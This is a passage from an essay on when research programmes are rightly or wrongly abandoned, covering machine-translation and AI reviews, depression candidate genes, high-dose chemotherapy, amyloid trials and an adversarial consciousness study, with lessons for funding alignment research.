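Nelson wrote that agencies had been losing hope in American machine translation and cutting funds for four or five years before ALPAC, the report often said to have killed it. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Some others outlasted the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. For the agencies, ALPAC mostly confirmed a change that was well under way, but it had a larger effect on everyone else. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards, an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful".

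In the British case, the steer suggests that the council was already leaning towards restraint. It also had its own specialist reports besides Lighthill's survey. Yet it published critical replies alongside the survey, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted only a justification. It's hard to say how the council would have acted if Lighthill had been enthusiastic.

The evidence that a review caused a change is strongest for the Zinder review. The board appointed the committee because of complaints, but the committee reached specific conclusions that went against the interests of the programme's managers, and the board adopted them and followed up. NIH also closed the children's study as soon as its advisers called it unfeasible. But it had received a more encouraging review six months earlier and had responded by asking a second group a narrower question. If that group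 had said yes, NIH might have gone ahead, though it would still have had to find the money.

### What it costs to stop too early

One can argue that ALPAC and Lighthill stopped useful work, because machine translation now works well enough for everyday use and AI programs read handwriting, understand speech and write software. *Theoretical and practical objectives of early machine translation in the 1950-60s*, by the historian Léon, describes "a profusion of ideas" in the early years of machine translation. Even the old methods still had some use. One of the four systems that ALPAC quoted as typical of poor output was an early relative of SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force began using in 1970 and the European Commission bought a few years later.

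ALPAC also underestimated how useful machine translation would be if it succeeded. It measured demand by what the government was buying at 1960s prices, about $13 million worth a year, and concluded that such a small market didn't justify much research. When translation became almost free, people wanted far more of it. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only government readers of Russian and ignoring international trade. He thinks this damaged American work on other languages for two decades, while Europe and Japan made progress.

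In Britain, the council's successor asked for a new review of AI in 1982. Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill nine years earlier, wrote it with another Cambridge mathematician, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. They recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. When Lighthill was shown their report, he defended his own and claimed that the changes after 1973 had helped.

In the reviewers' favour, the approaches they criticised mostly didn't lead to the later successes. Machine translation in the 1960s relied largely on hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. The systems that eventually replaced this approach learned from huge collections of existing translations, at first with statistics and later with neural networks. Nobody in 1966 had enough digital text or computing power to do this. Another ten years of funding for the old approach might have produced a better SYSTRAN,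 but probably not modern machine translation.

Lighthill's record is more mixed. He was right that the general problem-solving programs of his day couldn't cope with large problems, and his advice to build in detailed knowledge anticipated the commercial expert systems of the 1980s. He also saw some value in research on neural networks, which he put in category C. But he was wrong to think that general methods would keep performing worse than specialised ones. Today's most capable systems are very general and learn from data instead of relying on programmers to supply their knowledge.

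The reviewers' judgments of methods were generally sounder than their judgments of goals. The most harm came when people extended a fair verdict on one method to related work. ALPAC's sponsors foresaw this risk. Before publication, Pierce wrote a statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, explained that people feared the report would end support for that field too. The statement appeared at the front of the report, but many linguists and computer scientists still concluded that machine translation was hopeless.

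A funder who ends an alignment agenda could reduce this risk by stating which method failed and what discovery would justify trying again. Yngve's remark about understanding could have served as such a condition for machine translation if someone had defined "understand" well enough to test it. The funder could also keep a few people working on the problem by other means, as the Zinder committee did by opening its programme to newcomers.

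The harm done by wrongly abandoning a line of research also depends on who else is still working on it. When Britain cut back on AI research, American laboratories continued, and British researchers could later learn from them. Alignment research has far fewer funders, so if the largest wrongly gives up on an agenda, there may be nobody still working on it who could show that the decision was a mistake.

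## Research programmes tested by large trials and replications

In each of those four cases a committee had to weigh mixed evidence. Other long-running programmes have been tested by studies large enough to check their main claim directly, and three from medicine and psychiatry had very different outcomes. Geneticists had mostly given up looking for individual "depression genes" before the largest test of the idea appeared, though some researchers carried on afterwards. Doctors largely abandoned high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer within a few years of its first large trials. Researchers kept pursuing the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease through about twenty years of failed trials. Two trials then succeeded, and researchers still disagree about how much those results matter.

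### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37% of the variation in depression risk. In the 1990s, measuring variants across the whole genome was too expensive, so researchers chose a *candidate gene*, one that could plausibly affect mood, and picked a common variant of it that was easy to measure. They then checked whether the variant was more common in people with depression than in other people. The most popular choice was 5-HTTLPR, a variant in a gene that affects how the brain handles serotonin, the chemical that many antidepressants act on.

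Early studies reported links between 5-HTTLPR and depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with the short version of 5-HTTLPR. This offered an explanation for the inconsistency, because a study that ignored stress could miss the gene's effect. By 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations.

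The main warning sign was that the studies were small. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 103 studies of genes and environments in psychiatry, which had a median sample of 345 people. In that review, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them succeeded. Failed replications also tended to be larger than successful ones.

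By then researchers could run genome-wide association studies, which compare millions of variants in very large samples without choosing genes in advance. The strongest variant in a 2018 study of depression had such a small effect that a team would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By the same calculation, a study of 345 people would detect it about 6% of the time, while a variant with no effect would produce a false positive 5% of the time. If candidate genes had effects of this size, a positive result from a typical study had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

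### The test of 18 genes

Border and colleagues identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for links to depression. They preregistered their main analyses and used genetic data from 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. They tried several definitions of depression and checked whether the genes mattered more for people who had experienced childhood abuse, adult trauma or poverty.

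For 16 of the 18 genes, most studies had focused on a single variant. The team ran about 128 tests of whether these variants affected depression directly. At their threshold, chance would produce 0.4 significant results on average, and they found one. Its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would require more than 100,000 people. They also ran 512 tests of whether a variant's effect depended on a person's experiences. Chance would produce between one and two significant results, and they found none. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. One, DRD2, showed a link in one set of data but not in the other.

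Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies might miss a real effect because they measured depression crudely, ignored stress, and left out variants like 5-HTTLPR that standard genetic tests don't read directly. Border and colleagues tested these explanations. They inferred the missing variants from nearby DNA and included measures of stress. They also simulated data in which half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma were decided by coin toss. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of finding.

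Their data could also detect effects known to be real. People who reported childhood abuse had about 1.7 times the odds of depression. The team also tested the 16 strongest variants from a genome-wide study in a separate sample, where three replicated, within the two to seven they had expected. A funder could ask for the same kind of check whenever a team reports that a method failed, because a test that can't detect a real effect will also produce a null result.

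### Who had already moved on

Border and colleagues concluded that researchers should abandon these hypotheses, but much of the field already had. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2014 review, counted more than 1,500 search results and almost 200 tested genes, with "few robust findings". A year later, *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* described how genome-wide studies had quickly replaced candidate-gene studies, even though they hadn't yet clearly identified variants for depression either. Geneticists had reason to expect that they would, because the method was already working for other conditions. By 2018, it had found 44 variants linked to depression.

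However, Border and colleagues found that the number of papers on the old candidate genes hadn't fallen. The most likely explanation is that geneticists stopped studying these genes, while other researchers, who could study one gene in a few hundred patients at low cost, continued.

Some candidate-gene research on depression continued after 2019. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*, tested three candidate genes together with two environmental factors. In 2021, *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* found no link between the disorder and any of the six genes in a Pakistani sample, yet recommended studying the same six "in more detail". That recommendation is close to pure reaffirmation, although the paper's call for larger genome-wide studies was sensible.

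Other papers did respond to the evidence. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2023 study of genes for a brain-signalling system, cited Border and colleagues and took its own null results as further support for genome-wide methods. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, still collected reports that exercise helps people with certain variants more than others, but warned that a large, reliable effect from any one common variant was unlikely. *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era*, published in August 2026, accepted that the candidate gene approach had been a fragile way to explain who becomes ill and proposed using it to study how patients respond to drugs, a use that needs its own evidence.

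### Why high-dose chemotherapy spread before the trials

Chemotherapy also damages bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and this limits the dose a patient can survive. According to *Blood cell-derived transplants at 40*, experiments in the 1960s cured leukaemia in mice with doses high enough to destroy their marrow. In 1984 the researchers Hryniuk and Bush argued that dose intensity mattered in advanced breast cancer too. Doctors could give a very high dose by removing and freezing some of the patient's marrow beforehand and returning it afterwards. They later used blood-forming cells collected from the bloodstream instead.

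The first results looked excellent. *High-dose carboplatin, thiotepa and cyclophosphamide (CTC) with peripheral blood stem cell support*, from 1995, describes a study of 85 women whose cancer stayed away much longer than it had in earlier patients, although the treatment killed 12% of them. But comparing new patients with earlier ones can mislead, because doctors usually offered transplants to younger, fitter women whose tumours had already responded to ordinary chemotherapy. For example, if half of all patients respond and live for 30 months on average, while the rest live for 10, the average for earlier patients as a whole is 20 months. A hospital that transplants only the responders will report an average of 30 months, even if the transplant does nothing.

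Transplants also became much safer. Among 19,291 patients who received their own cells back for various diseases, deaths from treatment within 100 days fell from 22% in 1990 to 5% in 1995. The lower death rate removed one objection to the procedure but did not show that it worked better than ordinary chemotherapy.

American insurers at first refused to pay for an experimental transplant treatment. Patients sued, and in 1993 a California jury ordered an insurer to pay $89 million for refusing to cover Nelene Fox, who had since died. Several states then required insurers to cover the treatment. Hospitals earned a lot from transplants, and patients with few other options wanted them. Tens of thousands of women had the treatment. Trials recruited slowly because patients could get the treatment without joining one, and those who joined might be assigned to ordinary chemotherapy. One trial in Philadelphia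 took about seven years.

### The trials of 1999 and the fraud

In 1995 Werner Bezwoda, a cancer specialist in Johannesburg, reported a randomised trial of 90 women with advanced breast cancer. The women given high-dose chemotherapy lived for a median of 90 weeks, twice as long as the others. *High-dose chemotherapy of metastatic breast cancer*, a 1997 article that cited the trial, expressed hope that the first randomised trials had brought researchers to the "end of the beginning".

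In May 1999 researchers presented five randomised trials at the annual meeting of American cancer specialists, and four found no survival benefit. In the Philadelphia trial, 32% of the women with advanced cancer who had transplants were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those who had ordinary chemotherapy. The largest trial included nearly 800 women whose cancer hadn't spread far but was likely to return. It found no difference in survival, and the high-dose treatment killed about 7% of those who received it.

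The fifth trial, also from Bezwoda, reported a large benefit. American researchers hoped to repeat it on a larger scale, so they visited Johannesburg early in 2000 to check the records. The records didn't support the published account, and Bezwoda admitted misrepresenting the treatment given to the comparison group. His university dismissed him. Auditors later checked the 1995 trial, found records for only 61 of its 90 patients, and concluded that its results were unreliable too. The journal then retracted the 1995 paper.

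The fraud probably didn't change the final verdict, since the other trials would have counted heavily against the treatment anyway. But for four years it gave supporters the kind of evidence sceptics had asked for. People discovered it because they wanted to use the result and checked the original data. A funder who hears of one very good result among several disappointing ones should audit that result before paying anyone to build on it.

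Supporters of transplants explained the negative trials by saying that it was too early to see the full benefit and that the comparison groups in two trials had received unusually strong chemotherapy. Both points were reasonable, and longer follow-up could test the first. Later analyses that combined the trials found that high doses delayed the return of the disease somewhat but didn't clearly help women live longer. As late as 2012, Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled trials in high-risk patients because individual trials had conflicted (*High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy*).

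Doctors and patients began to abandon the procedure before that analysis appeared. In the United States, the number of transplants for breast cancer fell by more than half within about a year of the 1999 meeting, and the procedure became rare soon afterwards. This was a quick response to the meeting, but by then doctors had been offering the treatment for more than a decade.

### The amyloid hypothesis and its failed trials

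People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps, or plaques, of a protein fragment called amyloid-β in their brains, and tangles of another protein, tau, inside their nerve cells. The amyloid hypothesis is that a build-up of amyloid starts a chain of events that produces the tangles and eventually kills the cells. Researchers had good reason to believe it, because some families inherit mutations that increase production of harmful forms of amyloid and develop the disease unusually young. If the hypothesis is right, removing amyloid early enough should slow or prevent the disease.

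In 1999 researchers reported that immunising mice against amyloid reduced Alzheimer's-like damage in their brains. Drug companies then developed antibodies that bind to amyloid in people, but for years these failed. *From Better Diagnostics to Earlier Treatment* reports that two trials of the antibody gantenerumab, each with close to 1,000 participants, found no clinical benefit, although scans showed that the drug had removed plaque.

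Critics also pointed to people who have plaques but no dementia. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* cites an American study in which more than 60% of people over 85 had substantial amyloid but fewer than 10% developed dementia. The paper argues that supporters answered such findings with auxiliary assumptions, such as a very long delay between amyloid and symptoms, instead of revising the theory.

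Nearly every other approach to Alzheimer's disease had failed too. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* cites an analysis of 244 compounds tested between 2002 and 2012, of which regulators approved one. A failed amyloid drug is therefore weaker evidence against the amyloid hypothesis than it would be in a disease where good ideas usually lead to working drugs.

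### Wrong stage, wrong dose or wrong form

Supporters gave three main explanations for the failures. Treatment might have started too late, after the damage could continue without amyloid. The doses might have been too low to remove enough amyloid. Or the drugs might have targeted the wrong form of it. Amyloid exists as single molecules, small soluble clusters and solid plaques, and the clusters might do most of the harm.

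Companies paid for large trials of all three:

| Explanation | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients were too ill | Solanezumab in 2,129 people with mild dementia, reported in 2016 | No significant benefit |
| Treatment must start before symptoms | Solanezumab in about 1,170 people with amyloid but no symptoms, reported in 2023 | No benefit |
| The dose was too low | Gantenerumab at higher doses than in an earlier failed trial, reported in 2022 | No significant benefit |
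| The drugs targeted the wrong form | Lecanemab, which binds best to soluble clusters, in 1,795 people, reported in 2022 | Slower decline |

The dose explanation had some independent support. In early tests of donanemab, another antibody, a single dose changed the amount of amyloid on brain scans only above 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*. A trial at a lower dose would therefore have been a poor test of whether reducing amyloid helps patients.

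Biogen used the same explanation, less convincingly, for a third antibody, aducanumab. It stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. When it analysed more of the data, it found a benefit in one trial but not the other, and argued that too few people in the second had received the full dose for long enough. This might have been true, but Biogen had found the pattern by looking through results it already had. US regulators approved the drug in 2021 and required another trial. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 and ended that trial early, leaving the question unanswered.

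### Lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab's early results also needed explaining. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* (Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz, 2026) describes an intermediate-sized (phase 2) trial in which 854 people received lecanemab or a placebo. Before the trial, the researchers set a target of at least an 80% probability that the drug slowed decline by a quarter or more after 12 months. The best dose reached 64%, so the trial missed its target. At 18 months, however, people on that dose had declined roughly 27 to 30% less than those on placebo.

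A company could have presented the 18-month result as the real one and stopped there. Instead, lecanemab's developers ran a new trial with that dose and that length of treatment. The main measure was the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale on which doctors rate memory, judgement and daily life, with higher scores meaning worse dementia. The new trial succeeded, and donanemab succeeded in another large trial a few months later:

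| Drug | People in trial | Worsening on placebo | Worsening on drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab, 18 months | 1,795 | 1.66 points | 1.21 points | 0.45 |
| Donanemab, 76 weeks | 1,736 | 2.42 points | 1.72 points | 0.70 |

The donanemab trial's main measure was a different scale, which runs from 0 to 144. Across all participants, people on the drug lost 10.2 points and people on placebo lost 13.1, so the drug group declined 22% less. Among those with less tau in their brains, the drug group declined 35% less. The two trials enrolled different kinds of patient, so the table can't show which drug is better.

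Neither lecanemab nor donanemab restored lost abilities. If decline is steady, taking lecanemab for 18 months delays it by about five months. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of people on lecanemab and 24.0% on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo. Most people with swelling had no symptoms, but investigators in the donanemab trial attributed three deaths in the donanemab group and one in the placebo group to the treatment.

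### How supporters and critics read the results

Supporters can reasonably say that the trials settled one question, because people who lost most of their amyloid declined more slowly. *Cell-specific copper dyshomeostasis mechanism in Alzheimer’s disease*, a paper on the role of metals in the disease, says the results revived the hypothesis and that lecanemab fits the version in which soluble clusters cause the harm.

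Donanemab makes that last point less convincing. It was designed to bind to plaques, so it should have failed if plaques were the wrong target. *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* points out that it may also bind to some soluble amyloid, but a theory that allows for this no longer predicts which antibodies will work. A simpler explanation is that an antibody has to remove a lot of amyloid to work, whatever form it targets.

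Supporters also cite a later analysis of the donanemab trial. Epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer’s progression* (2025) reports that researchers divided 1,582 participants into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment and found that this level accounted for 87% of the variation between groups in decline on the CDR-SB. Averaging over groups hides most of the differences between individuals, so the figure is of little use for predicting any one patient's decline. People whose amyloid cleared easily may also have differed in other ways.

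Critics mostly object to the size of the benefit. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used*, published in 2025, accepts that the trials supported the hypothesis but opposes treating patients with the drugs. It is useful to separate the hypothesis from the treatment because amyloid could play a part in the disease even if removing it does patients too little good to be worth the risk.

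In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, which combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The review called the drugs' effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia "trivial", and advised researchers to concentrate on treatments that work in other ways.

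Many specialists objected to combining those trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), twelve of the trials tested drugs that had missed their main targets, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested drugs now in use. Bart De Strooper, a dementia researcher at University College London, said the review turned progress into "statistical noise". His colleague Robert Howard addressed a different point, noting that the benefits in individual trials had always been small, at around 2% of the scales' range.

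How to combine the trials depends on the question. A patient deciding whether to take lecanemab needs to know what lecanemab does, so the failed drugs are irrelevant. Someone judging the amyloid programme has to include the failures, but should give less weight to drugs that removed little amyloid. Selection alone doesn't explain the two best results out of 17 trials, since both had p-values below 0.001. If none of the drugs worked, the chance that even one of 17 trials would show a benefit that clear is below 1%.

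The evidence in late 2026 favours the modest claim that removing a lot of amyloid slightly slows early Alzheimer's disease over about 18 months. Studies that followed patients for longer suggest that the benefit lasts, but everyone in them eventually received the drug, so *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer’s disease*, for instance, had to compare its patients with people from a separate study. The evidence is much weaker for the bolder claim that amyloid drives the disease after symptoms appear, because patients kept getting worse after most of the amyloid was gone.

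### A rival aimed at tau

The drug diranersen reduces tau instead of amyloid. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports interim results from a phase 2 trial, presented in November. After 96 weeks, people on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38% less on the CDR-SB than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points. That is larger than the differences for lecanemab and donanemab, but the trial covered a longer period and different patients.

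Higher doses did no better than 60 milligrams, which Bell (2026) describes as unexplained in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs*. A small dose may be enough, or the 60-milligram group's result may have been partly due to chance. Lecanemab was in a similar position after its phase 2 trial, and a new trial that fixes the dose in advance could settle the question for this drug too.

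Success for the tau drug diranersen wouldn't refute the amyloid hypothesis, which already says that amyloid causes the tau tangles. A drug that acts later in this chain could work better in people who already have symptoms. The amyloid hypothesis might therefore be able to explain the drug's success, but Lakatos's test requires a rival theory.

### When a rescue explanation is a prediction

The solanezumab trial in mild dementia is a good example of a rescue explanation tested properly. Two earlier trials had failed, but patients with mild disease seemed to have done better. The company turned the explanation that those trials had treated patients at the wrong stage into a falsifiable prediction about a particular drug, patient group and scale. It then ran a new trial only in patients with mild disease, which also failed. Biogen's explanation for aducanumab could have been tested in the same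 way, but nobody finished the trial.

Even honest tests of each explanation put the hypothesis itself at little risk. When a trial in early patients failed, supporters could blame the dose or the form, and when a trial at a higher dose failed, they could blame the stage. With three possible explanations, a programme can run severe tests for twenty years and always have one left to explain the latest failure. Even so, each failure should have lowered confidence in the hypothesis.

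*A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* addresses all three explanations together. It is testing a drug that removes plaque effectively, at a dose that has already slowed decline, in people who have amyloid but no symptoms. The trial has an estimated 2,996 participants, including about 800 in a shorter safety study. Its main results are expected to be complete in November 2027.

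If the "too late" explanation is right, donanemab should help people without symptoms considerably more than it helped those with symptoms. A benefit of the same modest size would support the drug but not the explanation. If there is no benefit, supporters could still say that treatment must begin ten years earlier, and critics could fairly ask why nobody had mentioned this before the trial. Supporters who already believe treatment must begin that early should put it in writing now.

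Caspi proposed that a candidate gene affects the risk of depression only in people under stress, a prediction that could be tested in new samples. After large studies found no such interaction, some researchers suggested that it might exist for some other kind of stress or depression. This explained the failure, but they did not specify which kind would show the effect.

### What seems to have made change quick or slow

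Three cases chosen because they are well known can't establish what causes researchers in a field to change their minds. The cases differ in too many ways, and a programme that faded after one good study might never have become famous enough to include. The cases can still suggest what to look for, and they count against a few simple explanations.

A clear outcome probably helped in breast cancer. Everyone agreed that women took the risk of a transplant in order to live longer, and whether a patient is alive after three years leaves little to interpret. In Alzheimer's disease, researchers agreed to use the CDR-SB but not on how large a difference would matter. The donanemab researchers did define a meaningful change for an individual as one point for people with mild cognitive problems and two for people with mild dementia. Critics can point out that the average benefit was below both figures,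 though supporters can answer that a threshold for one person's decline doesn't apply to an average difference between groups. Both sides could have settled this before the trial, when neither knew which answer would suit them.

The fields also differed in what people could switch to. A doctor who stopped offering transplants in 1999 could immediately return to ordinary chemotherapy, and geneticists who moved to genome-wide studies could keep their careers and much of their equipment. But an Alzheimer's researcher who gave up on amyloid in 2015 had no other approach with a better record.

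Money explains less than one might expect about whether a programme stops after a failed trial. Drug companies funded all 17 trials in the Cochrane review and had a strong financial reason to continue after a failure. But hospitals also earned a great deal from transplants, and they stopped. In that case, powerful insurers had money at stake on the other side. They had never wanted to pay for the transplants and could now cite four trials.

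The resources and cooperation needed to continue a programme may matter more. A transplant needed a hospital, an insurer and a patient willing to risk death, any of whom could refuse once the results were out, whereas a candidate-gene study needed only a few hundred blood samples and a journal. Many alignment methods are similarly easy to continue. For example, a student with a modest computing budget can keep training sparse autoencoders whatever Google DeepMind decides.

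## Predictions and stopping rules written in advance

Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis usually explained failed drug trials only after the fact. Researchers and funders can avoid this by writing down, before they see any results, what they expect and what they will do if they are wrong.

### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, researchers post a dated, public record of their hypotheses and analysis plans before they collect the data. They can still change the plan, but readers can compare the original with the finished paper. For example, if a team registers a plan to test a lie detector on three kinds of lie and the paper covers only two, readers can see that one is missing and ask why.

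Preregistration doesn't help much if journals reject studies that find no effect. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) argues that these rejections have distorted psychology's published record. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the results exist. The journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

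*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Of the ordinary papers, 96% found support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the registered reports.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show how much difference the format makes, because researchers choose which format to use. Someone who doubts a hypothesis has a good reason to choose a registered report, since the journal will publish a negative result. Many early registered reports also repeated older experiments that people had begun to distrust, so the hypotheses they tested were probably more likely to be false. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias only a "plausible factor" in the gap.

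The choice of hypotheses can't easily explain the whole gap. If ordinary studies had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is generous for psychology, only 80% of them would find support even if every hypothesis were true. The choice of hypotheses could then explain at most 36 of the 52 percentage points, and the other 16 would need another explanation, such as selective reporting.

In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers, because there was little evidence on whether the format reduced bias as intended. Matching removes some of the differences between the two groups, but papers are hard to match on how much the researchers believed their hypothesis.

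### A test of two theories of consciousness

Preregistration lets a team choose its own test. In an adversarial collaboration, people with rival views design a study together and agree in advance what each view predicts. The Cogitate consortium did this for two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan in February 2023, four months before the team announced its results. The full paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*.

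Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Its supporters call this burst of activity "ignition" and think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important for it.

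The researchers showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. For the first two groups, the team used a third of the data to refine its analysis and kept the rest for the real test.

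| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person is seeing? | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | The prefrontal cortex carried the type of picture, but not which face or object it was, and showed little sign of which way it faced |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; ignition at the start but not at the end |
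| Which areas become synchronised? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure supported neither theory |

The missing second ignition was the most serious result against GNWT. The theory's supporters had expected the brain to broadcast a picture's disappearance, because it changes what a person experiences. *An adversarial collaboration to critically evalutate theories of consciousness*, a version of the paper in a doctoral thesis, reports that none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern at the predicted times. The same analysis could detect the pattern, since it found it in about ten electrodes in visual areas.

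The most serious result against IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony, because under IIT, connections within the network determine what a person experiences. IIT passed the test of lasting activity, but Stanislas Dehaene, who represented GNWT, considered this a weak test, arguing that anyone familiar with those brain regions would have predicted the same thing. The consortium agreed that the successful predictions were also consistent with other theories, and gave more weight to the failures.

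The consortium tried to keep supporters of the theories away from the data, but the separation wasn't complete. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* credits Melanie Boly, one of the representatives of integrated information theory, as a lead investigator at one of the hospitals that made the electrode recordings.

### How each side responded

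Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who represented IIT, wrote that the results supported the theory's overall claim. They thought the missing synchrony was quite possibly due to a shortage of electrodes. The analysis had 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Their point is reasonable, because doctors place electrodes where the patient needs them. Rivals can prevent this kind of dispute by agreeing beforehand how much data a test needs to count.

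Dehaene accepted that some results challenged GNWT but said they did "not seem insurmountable". He suggested that people had noticed each picture and then thought about something else, so they never paid attention to its disappearance. That may be true, but the agreed interpretation assumed that people experienced each picture for as long as it was there. Dehaene proposed testing his explanation by making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object slip behind a screen. He said this "could yield different results", but he didn't say what he would conclude if the results stayed the same.

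Dehaene also accepted that ignition can begin earlier than he had first thought, which is a small update to the theory's details. In a February 2026 lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (Dehaene, 2026), he still presented ignition as a key prediction of GNWT. The study did find ignition when pictures appeared, so the lecture doesn't show whether he has changed his mind about the second ignition.

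Neither side gave up its theory, and the study's design didn't require them to. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain because the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test. They warned that supporters could revise those claims and keep the core, as Lakatos would have expected. They declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

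Some critics thought this was too lenient on IIT. IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. The New York Times (2025) reported a related complaint that the experiment hadn't tested the fundamental parts of the theory. It also quoted a reply from Tononi and colleagues that an earlier letter from the critics had "much fervor and little fact". If the critics are right, IIT could have survived failing every test in the study. A funder planning a similar study of an alignment agenda should check whether any of the agreed results would count against the agenda's central claim.

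A bet between Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers had a clearer outcome. In 1998 Koch bet a case of wine that scientists would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. But the bet was about progress in the whole field, so he could concede without giving up IIT.

Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that an adversarial collaboration may change the wider community's minds even if it doesn't change the rivals'. That community includes funders, who can use the agreed predictions to see which explanations came only after the results, and can redirect their money even if the researchers they support haven't changed their views.

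A follow-up study in monkeys and mice may soon provide more evidence. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Koch and Tononi, describe it in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. If recordings with many more electrodes still find no lasting synchrony, IIT's supporters can no longer blame a shortage of electrodes. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the original study revealed more about gaps in measurement than about the theories. Rivals who agree on a test can still face Duhem's problem, that a failed prediction may be due to a flaw in the test's other assumptions rather than in the theory.

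The first study took seven years, from a meeting in Seattle in 2018 to publication in 2025. Alignment researchers can't wait that long, but most wouldn't have to, because they can run many of their experiments on released models without recruiting patients or booking scanners.

### Investing more after bad news

Agreed predictions are of little use if whoever decides on funding ignores them. Psychologists call investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it *escalation of commitment*. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played executives dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to fund in the first round, and others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Both groups then learned how that division had done and had another $20 million to divide.

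Students who had made the first choice themselves and heard that it had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave it around $9 million. This was only a role-play, but a programme officer who has defended a grant in front of colleagues probably feels more pressure to justify it than the students did.

This suggests that someone else should decide on the renewal. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that they recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers left. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested remedies more directly by asking managers whether to keep a failing product. Bringing in a new decision-maker and committing to a stopping rule in advance each reduced commitment to the product.

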